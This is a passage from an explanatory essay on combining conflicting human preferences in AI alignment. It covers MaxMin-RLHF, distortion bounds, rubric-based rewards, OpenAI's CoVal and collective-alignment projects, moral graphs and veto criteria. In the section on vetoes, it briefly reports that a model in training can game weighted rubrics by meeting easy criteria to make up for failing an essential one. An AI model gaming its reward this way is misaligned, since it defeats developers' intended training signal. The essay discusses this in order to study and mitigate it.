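As $\alpha$ approaches zero, this becomes the plain average, and as $\alpha$ goes to negative infinity, it approaches the minimum. In the example, A stays ahead until $\alpha$ falls to about −4, so B wins only if the developer cares a good deal about the worse-off group. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the ranking. Park and colleagues say that the family satisfies six axioms, including the Pigou-Dalton principle that moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one must not make things worse.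 The family satisfies that principle only when $\alpha$ is zero or negative. With $\alpha = 1$, rewards of 1 and 0 score 0.62, but equalizing them at 0.5 each lowers the score to 0.5.

MaxMin-RLHF, a method that Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the minimum to groups. It sorts raters into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward $r_g$ for each group $g$, and trains the policy to maximise

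$$\min_g\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_g(y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Without the penalty, the best policy in the example gives A 47% of the time and B 53%. Each group then has an average utility of 0.53, whereas always giving A would leave group 2 with 0 and always giving B would leave group 1 with 0.1. Because the method takes the minimum after averaging over the policy's responses, it can favour a lottery between two responses over always giving either one, as Diamond wanted.

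The policy would be the same if group 2 had 1% of the raters instead of 40%. This protects small minorities, but it also lets a tiny group's interests outweigh large losses to everyone else. The arbitrary zero affects the result here too. If the fitted rewards for group 2 were all 1 lower, group 2 would look worse off whatever the policy did, and training would always choose B. The limits on individual losses in *Algorithmic Impact* are a compromise between the sum and the minimum, and they include protecting the worst-off person as a special case.

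### Interests and moral judgments

So far "utility" has covered anything that makes a rater prefer one response to another, and the same click can record either an interest or a moral judgment. For example, a dying patient who asks about the law has an interest in a clear answer, while a rater who ranks A last because assisted dying seems wrong to them is making a moral judgment.

A developer can reasonably trade interests against one another, for example by giving many users a slightly longer answer to avoid an omission that would endanger a few. But someone who says an answer is morally wrong thinks the people who disagree are mistaken, however many there are, and isn't asking for a share of the benefits. Adding up utilities treats satisfying their conviction as a benefit to them and gives it more weight the angrier they are, although anger doesn't strengthen their argument.

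Defenders of adding values together can exclude some preferences from the sum. Harsanyi excluded malice and envy, and a developer could count only the interests of people affected by a response. Moral judgments could then serve as evidence about the right answer, as votes do in jury theorems. But ordinary comparison data don't show whether a label expresses the labeler's interests or a moral judgment.

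Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that preferences leave out the content of people's values, that some values are incommensurable, and that a rational person need not obey the expected-utility axioms. If they're right about incommensurability, the assumption of individual rationality fails, because a person may be unable to rank compassion against respect for life without being indifferent between them. They propose training AI systems to meet standards that the people concerned negotiate to suit each system's social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant.

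An assistant's role can settle some questions that adding up people's preferences handles badly. For example, a good assistant shouldn't flatter a user just because the user would enjoy it. The role settles less about assisted dying, where people who agree that an assistant should be impartial can still disagree about whether response B is impartial or evasive. Whoever writes the standard must combine their views, which is the aggregation problem again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could fairly reply that negotiating a standard, unlike adding up clicks, involves asking people for reasons that others can accept.

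Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, start from the need to justify an AI system to the people it affects. They argue that when members of a society disagree about what is valuable, developers should train systems on principles that result from a fair process. This explains why a group whose values are outweighed in the sum, such as Group 2, may accept that it lost and still object that nobody could give it a reason for the weights.

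But a fair process can still allow adding. Harsanyi's impartial chooser, who might turn out to be anyone, is also meant to model a fair process, and maximises the average. Rawls used a similar device and reached a principle that favours the worst off. A process with real participants also needs a way to decide when they still disagree. Gabriel and Keeling's argument is stronger against a developer who adopts a sum without consulting anyone than against a sum that people have agreed to use for some class of questions.

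### Do comparisons show how much people care?

Even if a developer has good reasons for maximising the sum and has chosen a common scale, the data may not show which response has the higher total. In the example, group 1 could value B at 0.8 instead of 0.1 and keep the same ranking.

| Value of B to group 1 | Average for A | Average for B | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.88 | B |
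| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.46 | A |

If raters always choose the response they value more, their comparisons are the same in both cases. So the standard fit ranks B first in both, which is right when group 1 values B at more than a third and wrong when it values B at less.

Inconsistent choices can help. If raters are more likely to contradict themselves when two responses are worth nearly the same to them, then the inconsistency carries information about intensity. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assumed that each rater $i$ has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley-Terry formula:

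$$P(i \text{ prefers } y \text{ to } z) = \sigma\big(\eta\,(u_i(y) - u_i(z))\big).$$

Here $\eta$ measures how decisive raters are. At $\eta = 10$, a rater choosing between two responses whose values differ by 0.1 picks the higher-valued one 73% of the time. Enough answers from one such rater would reveal the size of the gap.

Anonymous labels from many raters don't reliably reveal average utility, because the logistic curve that gives the chance of choosing a response flattens out as the difference in utility grows. Suppose 20% of raters value one response 1 higher than another, and 80% value it 0.1 lower. Its average utility is 0.12 higher. With $\eta = 10$, the minority almost always chooses it and the majority chooses it 27% of the time, so it loses with about 42% of the votes. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but its members can't choose a response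 more than 100% of the time. Procaccia and colleagues proved that with more than one rater, no RLHF algorithm can recover the average reward for every possible population, even from unlimited comparisons. Halpern and colleagues note that the problem would disappear only if the chance of choosing a response rose linearly with the difference in utility.

### How much welfare can a rule lose?

Since it is sometimes impossible to identify the response with the highest total utility, researchers study how far short of that total a rule can fall. Distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that the rule achieves. A distortion of 1 means the rule always finds the best response, while a distortion of 2 means it can achieve as little as half the best average utility.

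Gölz and colleagues proved that when each rater supplies one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

$$k(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

if there are many possible responses. Maximal lotteries, the distributions that Nash learning aims for, achieve exactly this figure. For standard RLHF without a penalty, which always gives the Borda winner, they proved an upper limit of $k(\eta)^2$. They also showed that its distortion exceeds $k(\eta)$ and grows at least as fast as $\eta$.

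| Decisiveness $\eta$ | Chance of picking a response worth 0.1 more | Distortion of maximal lotteries | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More decisive raters make matters worse. Their choices show more reliably which response they prefer, but a slight preference and a strong one become harder to tell apart.

The guarantee for maximal lotteries has a short proof. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, so for any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

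$$\sigma\big(\eta(u-v)\big) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\eta}{4}\,u - \big(\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12\big)\,v.$$

Let $u$ be a rater's utility for a response drawn from the lottery and $v$ their utility for the best response, and average over raters. The left side can't be negative, because a maximal lottery at least ties with every response. So $\frac{\eta}{4}$ times the lottery's average utility is at least $\sigma(\eta)-\frac12$ times the best average utility, and dividing one coefficient by the other gives $k(\eta)$. The proof for the Borda winner has to use the inequality twice, so the factor is squared.

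To show that no rule does better, Gölz and colleagues constructed a population whose votes are uninformative. For example, with $\eta = 10$, about 4.8% of raters might value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The small group's strong preference balances the large group's weak one, so every comparison splits 50-50. The special response has five times the average utility of any other, but a developer can't tell from the votes which one it is.

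That ratio makes the loss sound larger than it is. The averages are 0.048 and 0.010, so the developer loses less than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. If everyone's utilities were higher by 1, the ratio would fall from 5 to 1.04 with no change in any preference. Distortion is therefore meaningful only if the utility scale has a meaningful zero, which isn't required to compare responses by their total utility. The example also works only if most raters care very little about any of the responses, and a developer who rescales each rater's utilities to run from 0 to 1 has assumed that they don't.

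Gölz and colleagues also found that RLHF can do much worse when it has to stay near a reference model, with distortion that grows exponentially in $\eta$. In their example, nearly all comparisons involve a popular response that the reference model almost never gives. The rewards of the other two responses then depend on how often each beats the popular one. A tiny minority that loves one of them can give it a higher reward than the other, even though the other has a far higher total value. Because the policy has to stay near the reference model, it can't move to the popular response and ends up favoring the worse of the other two. Nash learning keeps its guarantee because its policy at least ties with every other policy within the same distance of the reference model.

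*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traced the exponential loss to this mismatch between the comparison data and the reference model. (Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers.) They analysed RLHF with capped rewards and found that, in a representative range of penalty strengths, distortion grows roughly as $\eta B$, where $B$ bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. When the distributions match, RLHF is within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. Developers usually compare responses from some version of the model they are training, so extreme mismatches are probably uncommon, though reusing an old dataset on a new model could produce one.

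Losses on real ratings look smaller than the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, and kept other ratings to measure welfare. Nash learning had a distortion of 1.28 for the group it served worst. Their method, which lets the policy see which groups a user belongs to, reduced this to 1.08. It guarantees every group a distortion of at most $k(\eta)$ once there are enough data, even if the groups overlap. But coffee is an easy case, because one person's cup needn't affect anyone else's. If a chatbot gave each user their group's preferred verdict on assisted dying, it would satisfy more users, but other people could still object to what it told those users.

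### What would better questions reveal?

A developer can recover some of the missing information by asking each rater more than once. Repeating the same comparison $d$ times gives an estimate of how often the rater picks each response, and dividing the log-odds by $\eta$ gives the difference in utility. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) worked out how many repeats are needed to rank alternatives by average utility. If $\Delta$ is the smallest difference between two averages, the number of repeats a simple method needs grows as $1/\Delta^2$, because its estimates for individual raters are biased and adding more raters doesn't remove the bias. Better methods need only about $\log(1/\Delta)$ repeats, which is the slowest growth any method can achieve, so halving $\Delta$ adds a fixed number of repeats.

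One of the better methods changes how the developer scores wins. A rater who picks the same response five times out of five has infinite estimated log-odds, which would make any average that includes them unusable. Aiyer and Shao replace the logarithm with a difference of harmonic numbers, $H_{\text{wins}} - H_{\text{losses}}$, where $H_k = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1k$. Five wins out of five then score 2.28, and the remaining bias shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows.

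Most datasets don't have even a few repeated answers per rater. Aiyer and Shao note that LM Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. They assume that a rater answers independently each time. If raters instead repeated answers they remembered, their preferences would look stronger than they are.

Two different comparisons can be more useful than the same one twice. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) again treats a rater's utility as a weighted sum of a response's features. It assumes that each rater's weights form a vector of length 1, and that the developer can find a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction. One comparison per rater is then enough to find the response with the highest total utility. This doesn't contradict Gölz and colleagues,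 because giving every rater's vector the same length already assumes that nobody cares more than anyone else overall.

A rule that also depends on inequality, such as the average minus a multiple of the standard deviation, needs more than one comparison per rater. Suppose half of one population wants more detail and the other half wants less, while a second population divides the same way over tact. Every comparison splits 50-50 in both populations, so one answer per rater can't distinguish them. Two answers per rater can. Suppose each rater sees two pairs, and one response in each pair is much more detailed. That response is slightly more tactful in the first pair and slightly less tactful in the second. People who care only about detail choose the more detailed response both times or neither time, while people who care only about tact choose it once. Ge and colleagues proved that two comparisons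 per rater are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, so a developer could maximise a sum, a product or almost any other measure.

A single comparison also works if raters can say whether their preference is strong, which many datasets already record. Halpern and colleagues report that, in a different model and under suitable conditions, asking raters to pick the best of three responses reveals nearly everything about the distribution.

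Developers could also record how long raters take to choose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for one option or the other builds up until it reaches a threshold. Without the response times, the model gives the Bradley-Terry formula again. Evidence tends to build faster when the difference in utility is greater, so quick choices suggest strong preferences. The method counts each choice as $+1$ or $-1$, multiplies it by a weight that is larger for faster answers, and averages the results. With enough raters, this gives the average difference in utility, even if each rater is anonymous and chooses only once.

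In tests on simulated data and on real choices between smaller payments sooner and larger ones later, the method did as well as one given the threshold in advance. Estimates from choices alone stayed biased even with more data. The method hasn't been tested this way on language model responses, where a rater's speed also depends on the length of the text, the rater's fluency and whether the rater is paid by the item. Echenique and colleagues discuss a correction for time spent on things other than deciding, but a rater may spend minutes reading a long moral argument and only seconds judging it.

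Echenique and colleagues present response times as a way around Arrow's theorem, since they can be used to compare how strongly people feel. But the method assumes that all raters share the same threshold, and a cautious rater who waits for more evidence will seem to care less than a hasty one. Repeated comparisons have a similar problem, because how often a rater chooses the better response depends on their decisiveness, $\eta$, as well as on the utility difference. A rater with $\eta = 10$ and a utility difference of 0.1 chooses the better response 73% of the time, and so does a rater with $\eta = 2$ and a difference of 0.5. The sum should count the second rater's preference five times as much, but the two raters' choices give no way to tell them apart.

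## How do rubrics turn conflicting criteria into a score?

A comparison shows which response a rater prefers, but not why. A rubric lists the reasons in advance as criteria, and a judge model checks each response against them. If people also rate how much each criterion matters, the developer learns something about how strongly they feel about it.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested two ways of getting a reward from a rubric. In explicit aggregation, the judge model marks each criterion $c_j$ as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

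$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

In implicit aggregation, the judge model reads the whole rubric, including labels such as "essential" and "optional", and gives the response a single score from 1 to 10. It weighs the criteria against each other without an explicit formula.

The prompts Gunjal and colleagues used were mostly medical and scientific questions with reference answers. Language models used those answers to write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. For explicit aggregation, the researchers chose the weights by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for avoiding pitfalls, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. They then trained a small model on each kind of reward. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. On 1,000 medical conversations, a model trained this way scored 35.9%, against 23.9% for one trained on a judge model's marks without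 a rubric. Explicit weights were harder to tune but easier to inspect.

Using one generic rubric for every prompt did worse because it left out criteria specific to each question. This is a problem for moral questions, where a developer also needs specific criteria but has no reference answer to derive them from.

### Where conflicting values enter the score

Suppose a developer uses three criteria for the question about assisted dying.

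| Criterion | A: yes, with reasons | B: both sides, no verdict | C: a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| States an answer | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Presents each side fairly | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Avoids steering the reader | Not met | Met | Met |
| Score with equal weights | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

People could agree on every verdict in this table and still disagree about which response should win, because they might choose different criteria, weights, or ways of combining the scores. If they drop "avoids steering the reader", A and B tie at 0.5. If they keep all the criteria but give "states an answer" a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1, A wins with 0.6 to B's 0.4. If a response must state an answer to earn any reward, B and C get nothing, and if it must avoid steering the reader, A gets nothing.

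The list also favours balance, because two overlapping criteria reward it and only one rewards giving an answer. Adding a paraphrase of a criterion is like doubling its weight, so whoever writes the rubric can shift the result without changing any weights. No response can both state an answer and avoid steering the reader, so the highest possible score is 0.67.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives a more general formula that averages the reward over several possible rubrics. Most methods that write rubrics for individual prompts use only one per prompt. A developer could instead have each group write its own rubric and average the resulting rewards, but would then have to decide how much weight to give each group's rubric.

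### The discursive dilemma

In the table above, one judge decides whether a response meets each criterion. When several raters decide, the developer must also combine their verdicts. Suppose three raters check response B for accuracy about the law and for respect towards both sides.

| Rater | Accurate | Respectful | Meets both criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
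| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most raters think the response is accurate and most think it is respectful, but only one thinks it is both. The response passes if the developer takes a majority vote on each criterion but fails if the developer asks each rater for an overall verdict, even though every rater has been consistent.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this pattern in courts, where a majority of judges can accept each element of a claim while a majority rejects the claim itself. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit generalised the pattern, now known as the discursive dilemma, in 2002. They proved that when issues are linked in this way, no rule can treat all people alike, decide every issue by the same standard from people's verdicts on that issue alone, and produce complete and consistent collective judgments from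 every possible set of individual ones.

Longer rubrics can make the mismatch worse. With ten raters and ten criteria, each rater might fault the response on a different criterion. Every criterion would then pass by nine votes to one, even though no rater thinks the response meets all ten.

Adding scores avoids the problem, because averaging across criteria and then across raters gives the same result as averaging in the opposite order. With equal weights, the three raters' own scores for response B are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.67. Two thirds of raters pass the response on each criterion, so averaging within each criterion first also gives 0.67. The order matters again if the developer replaces the shares with majority verdicts, sets a pass mark or requires a response to meet several criteria together. If response B must meet both criteria to earn a reward of 1, voting on each criterion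 gives it 1, while averaging the raters' overall verdicts gives it 0.33.

Voting on each criterion has an advantage for factual criteria such as accuracy, because it pools what the raters know. It also gives the developer reasons to publish with the verdict. When the criteria express values, the developer needs another argument for passing a response that two of the three raters would reject.

### Criteria from a thousand people

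*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) built rubrics from criteria that members of the public rated and, in many cases, wrote. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw up to 20 artificial prompts on subjects where values conflict, with four responses that a language model had written to reflect different points of view. They ranked the responses, then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also add their own criteria, which nobody else rated.

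Language models then removed criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or contradictory, such as "be neutral and take a position on one side". That left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, or roughly 15 per prompt.

The full dataset keeps criteria that conflict with one another. One prompt is from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. People's criteria include stating a clear moral objection to discrimination and keeping a neutral tone instead of scolding the user. If $\bar r_i$ is the mean rating of criterion $i$ and $n_i$ is the number of people who rated it, a response's score on the full set is

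$$S(y) = \frac{1}{S_{\max}} \sum_{i\ \text{met by}\ y} \bar r_i\, n_i^{1/4},$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the highest achievable score for the prompt. A response loses points for doing something that people, on average, wanted it to avoid.

If everyone rated every criterion, this method would rank responses by the average of people's own scores. It is therefore a sum of the kind Harsanyi defended and has the same weaknesses. A rating of 10 may not mean the same thing to everyone, and some people may exaggerate their ratings.

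The fourth root gives slightly more weight to criteria that more people rated. A criterion that sixteen people rate 5 on average gets 5 × 2 = 10 points, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. A criterion that one person writes and rates 10 also gets 10 points. Summing the ratings would instead give the first criterion 80 points and the second 10.

Using the mean also hides disagreement. If half the raters give a criterion 8 and the other half give it −8, the criterion has no effect on the score, just as if nobody cared about it.

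### What the core rubric leaves out

Hitzig and colleagues also produced a smaller version, the core, with up to four criteria per prompt. Language models reworded every criterion as something a response should satisfy and merged redundant ones. With some human review, the process then selected the criteria with the highest average ratings that were compatible with each other. About 95% of prompts ended up with four criteria. A response's score is the fraction of its prompt's core criteria that it meets.

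The core discards the less popular side of a conflict and doesn't account for how strongly people felt about the criteria that remain. For the manager's question, a response earns credit for warning about the legal risks, challenging the stereotype, describing the business advantages of women leaders and not encouraging job advertisements aimed at men. The core drops both the moral objection and the request for a neutral tone, so a response can get full marks without saying discrimination is wrong. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core often reflects the dominant views among participants.

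Deciding which criteria are compatible is also a value judgment. In another example, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The core rubric has one criterion for a neutral tone without personal opinions and another for affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would see those as incompatible. GPT-5-Chat, one of OpenAI's models, received credit for both, but its published response never affirms that the relationships are morally equal. It leaves a blank for the family's own belief and recommends kindness and respect. Grading one criterion generously can therefore hide a conflict in the rubric.

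### How well do the scores match people's preferences?

To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones, who ranked responses to 140 of the prompts. Each prompt had three responses: the original favourite, a rewrite that a language model had made to meet more of the crowd's criteria, and a rewrite for general helpfulness and clarity.

| Comparison | Full set | Core |
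|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the crowd's ranking, new responses | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Agreement with the crowd's ranking, original responses | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Agreement with individual raters, new responses | Just over 60% | Just over 60% |

Each figure is the share of pairs in which the higher-scoring response was also the preferred one, so random guessing would give about half. Hitzig and colleagues built the crowd's ranking by averaging each response's place in people's rankings, a method called a Borda count.

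Because people disagree, a score can agree with the majority much more often than it agrees with individual raters. For example, if an average of 70% of raters sided with the majority on each pair, a score that picked the majority's choice on 75% of pairs would agree with individual raters only 60% of the time.

The figures were lower for the original responses, even though the same people had ranked those responses and rated the criteria, which should have made agreement easier. But a language model had written the original responses to express different viewpoints, while the new ones were all versions of one popular response. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets aren't straightforward to compare. Still, the original set looks more like the problem of choosing between opposing values, and the scores did only modestly better than chance on it.

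The full and core versions ordered about 90% of the new pairs the same way, so the discarded criteria rarely changed the result in this test. Those criteria could still matter, because a response that angers a minority may rank first for the crowd as a whole.

Hitzig and colleagues present the score mainly as a tool for diagnosis and research. It shows which criteria explain the difference between two models, and a developer can remove a disputed criterion to see whether the ranking changes. They warn that training a model to maximise the score could produce long, checklist-style answers and amplify biased criteria. Some disagreements also leave no stable target, so a low score doesn't always indicate a fault in the model.

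### From survey answers to OpenAI's rules

CoVal came from a larger project in which OpenAI compared the public's views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025), the same participants ranked responses without reading the Model Spec. The model GPT-5 Thinking ranked those responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

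The 80% agreement is hard to interpret because the Model Spec can be read in different ways and GPT-5 Thinking had already been trained on data about human preferences. Some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

OpenAI turned disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns in the rankings, drafted changes and kept those that brought the model's rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether people's written reasons supported them. OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals against safety policy, practical limits and wider social risks.

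OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the project, gives the wording of one change OpenAI adopted. The old rule allowed general persuasive political content unless it exploited the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them. The new wording clarifies that the content must be for a broad or unspecified audience, and that the rule applies whatever the topic, politician or party.

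OpenAI did not adopt two other requests that had considerable support. According to OwnYourAI, OpenAI turned down political content tailored to particular people because of the risk of large-scale targeting, and postponed erotica for consenting adults until it had done more work on safeguards. OpenAI's rules on political campaigning also prohibit individualised or segmented campaign messages, even if a person reviews them first.

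OpenAI used the public's rankings as evidence but made the final decision itself. It makes sense for the company to review the rankings, since a person judging one political message can't see the effect of millions of them. But OpenAI concentrated on preferences that people shared and did not ask participants to approve the final changes. The project therefore shows how public input can correct a developer's rules where most people agree, but not how to resolve cases where they don't.

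### Can people agree on which value is wiser?

In *OpenAI x DFT*, which OpenAI funded, the organisation Meaning Alignment tried to reduce the conflict between people's views before combining them. It asked 500 Americans to consider difficult prompts, such as one from a Christian girl thinking about an abortion. A chatbot asked each person how ChatGPT should respond and why, then wrote a value it found behind the answer on a card, which the person could edit. Someone who first suggested that the girl talk to a religious leader might end up with a card about having wise mentors.

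People then read short stories, written by a language model, about someone who moved from relying on one value to relying on another, and judged whether the person had become wiser. When most agreed and few disagreed, an arrow joined the two values, and the arrows together formed a "moral graph". For example, people thought a parent who moved from instilling discipline to encouraging curiosity had become wiser.

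Of the 71 possible arrows in its moral graph that had enough votes, Meaning Alignment dropped only two because people disagreed about the direction. Democrats and Republicans sometimes proposed different values but agreed that a third was wiser than either. CoVal's core is also based on agreement, but it drops criteria that conflict, while the moral graph identifies a value that people on both sides can accept.

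The agreement is encouraging, but the method probably makes it look stronger than it is. Each story presents the change as something the person has come to understand, which encourages people to agree. Broad values are also easier to accept than particular responses. Two people may agree that the girl needs wise mentors and still disagree about whom she should ask. A developer who trains a model on the graph has to turn each value back into criteria for responses, and the disagreement may return at that step. Meaning Alignment had not yet trained a model on the graph when it reported these results, and it expected satisfaction to fall once the graph had real consequences.

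The arrows are also majority judgments about pairs of values, so they could form a cycle. Requiring strong agreement makes this less likely. If the same people judge every pair consistently and each arrow has more than two thirds support, no three values can form a cycle.

### Why equal weights don't give equal influence

A rubric can produce an unintended reward even when everyone has approved it. Many judge models output a confidence score for whether a response meets a criterion, rather than a yes or no. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, showed that a criterion's actual influence depends on how sharply these scores separate responses that meet it from those that don't.

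They write the judge model's score on criterion $k$ as

$$D_k = a_k + \Delta_k Y_k + \varepsilon_k,$$

where $Y_k$ is 1 if the response really meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, $a_k$ is the average score of responses that don't meet it, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the remaining error. The reward gain, $\Delta_k$, is the difference between the average scores of responses that meet the criterion and those that don't. A criterion with weight $w_k$ therefore affects the average reward in proportion to $w_k\Delta_k$. In one dataset, with a judge model called Mistral-7B, the gains averaged about 22 and had a standard deviation of about 9.

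With $K$ equally weighted criteria, let $S_i$ be the number that response $i$ meets and $\bar\Delta$ the average gain. The difference between two responses' rewards splits exactly into three parts:

$$R_i - R_j = \underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i - S_j)}{K}}_{\text{base signal}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk})}_{\text{gain imbalance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\varepsilon_{ik} - \varepsilon_{jk})}_{\text{residual}}.$$

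The base signal is what the difference between two responses' scores would be if every criterion had the same gain and the judge model made no other errors. Unequal gains increase this difference when the response that meets more criteria also meets the ones with larger gains, and reduce it when the other response meets those.

In the assisted dying rubric, it is easier to tell whether a response states an answer than whether it is fair or steers the reader. Suppose the gains for these three criteria are 30, 6 and 6, and that A meets only the first while B meets the other two. The base signal favours B by 14/3, or about 4.7, but the gain imbalance favours A by about 10.7. With no residual, A wins by 6 points, even though the developer weighted the criteria equally and the judge model judged each one correctly. If moral criteria are usually vaguer than criteria about format or content, they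 may systematically have less influence on judge models' scores than their weights suggest.

Fan and colleagues found that rescaling each criterion's scores to equalize the gains, which they calculated from the true verdicts, usually made the rankings worse. The share of prompts with every response in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% in one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% in another. This happens partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies errors. In the example, a random error of 3 points is a tenth of the gain for "states an answer" but half the gain for fairness, so rescaling would make the fairness scores much noisier.

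The imbalance can also help a comparison about as easily as it can hurt one. The original scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the response that met more criteria, and 86.4% when it favoured the other response. Fan and colleagues therefore left the gains unequal but limited how much any one criterion can add to the difference between two responses. They set the limit from the typical low and high scores in the current group of responses. This method ranked responses better than the others they compared.

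One measure of a judge model's accuracy treats the response that meets more criteria as the better one. Counting the criteria equally is reasonable for testing whether the judge applies a rubric faithfully, but people who disagree about assisted dying may also disagree about whether the criteria should count equally. To know what a rubric rewards in practice, outsiders need both the published weights and how much the judge model's score rises when a response meets each criterion.

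### Rubrics from several points of view

A rubric written by one author may omit what other people care about. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write criteria in five roles: user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. In each role, the model wrote three to seven criteria and weighted them from 1 to 3. The team then pooled the criteria, removing only exact duplicates, and set each response's reward to the weighted share of criteria it met.

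Fu and colleagues deliberately kept criteria that were similar or in tension. They argue that asking another model to merge them would introduce that model's biases, and that when several roles make a similar point, it may mean the point is important. The second reason is fair if the roles reach the point independently, but one language model plays all five, so the repetition may also reflect a habit of that model. Repetition gives the point more weight whether or not it is important.

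A small judge model using the combined rubric identified the better response 51.2% of the time on RewardBench 2, a test with several wrong answers per question. Its accuracy was 43.9% with five pooled rubrics written without assigned roles, and 37.8% with the rubric from the best single role. The improvement therefore comes from the roles and not just from having more criteria. On difficult medical conversations, a model trained on the combined rubric scored 32.1%, compared with 28.7% for the best alternative.

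These tests mostly concern correctness and quality, so they show that several roles notice more problems than one, but not that the method treats opposing moral views fairly. An educator and a linguist have different expertise but may agree about assisted dying. Fu and colleagues note that moral questions may call for different roles. The weights would also need attention if the roles represented groups of people, because a role that writes seven criteria with a weight of 3 each has a total weight of 21, while one that writes three with a weight of 1 each has a total of 3.

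### Should some criteria be vetoes?

In a weighted sum, a response can make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. Suppose a rubric uses Gunjal and colleagues' weights and has one essential criterion, one important criterion and two optional ones. A response that fails only the essential criterion scores 0.57, while one that meets only the essential criterion scores 0.43. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) warns that a model can exploit this during training by meeting easier criteria to regain the reward it lost on a critical one.

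Several methods limit such trade-offs:

- *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* considers grouping criteria so that a response gets credit for the group only if it meets all of them.
- *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Otherwise the weighted sum applies.
- *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer AI agents, confines the penalty to one part of the rubric. Breaking a non-negotiable rule gives that part a penalty score, but the other parts still count.
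- *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) adjusts the scores of criteria that depend on one another. For example, a response shouldn't get full credit for supporting its answer well if it doesn't give an answer.

A veto suits values that people refuse to trade off, because no number of popular features can outweigh it. In CoVal, someone who thinks a response must never help forge adoption papers can rate that criterion no lower than −10, and enough popular features could still outweigh that rating.

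But a veto works only if people agree on it. If group 1 vetoes any response that doesn't state an answer and group 2 vetoes any response that steers the reader, no response satisfies both, and every response gets zero. Common training methods compare each response's reward with the average for the same prompt, so the model learns nothing when every reward is zero. If only one group has a veto, its criterion decides the outcome no matter how much weight the other group's criteria have.

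Vetoes also make the judge model's mistakes more damaging. If the judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a good response on each essential criterion, about 19% of good responses will get no reward under a rubric with four such criteria. With a weighted sum, responses would lose only part of their score from the same mistakes.

A veto is therefore easiest to justify when nearly everyone considers a criterion essential and a judge model can check it reliably. A developer can look for both conditions in data like CoVal's, using the spread of ratings as well as the mean. A ban on instructions for forging documents might well qualify. On assisted dying, neither "states an answer" nor "avoids steering the reader" would qualify, because each criterion has a group that rejects it.

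## Can raters gain by misreporting their values?

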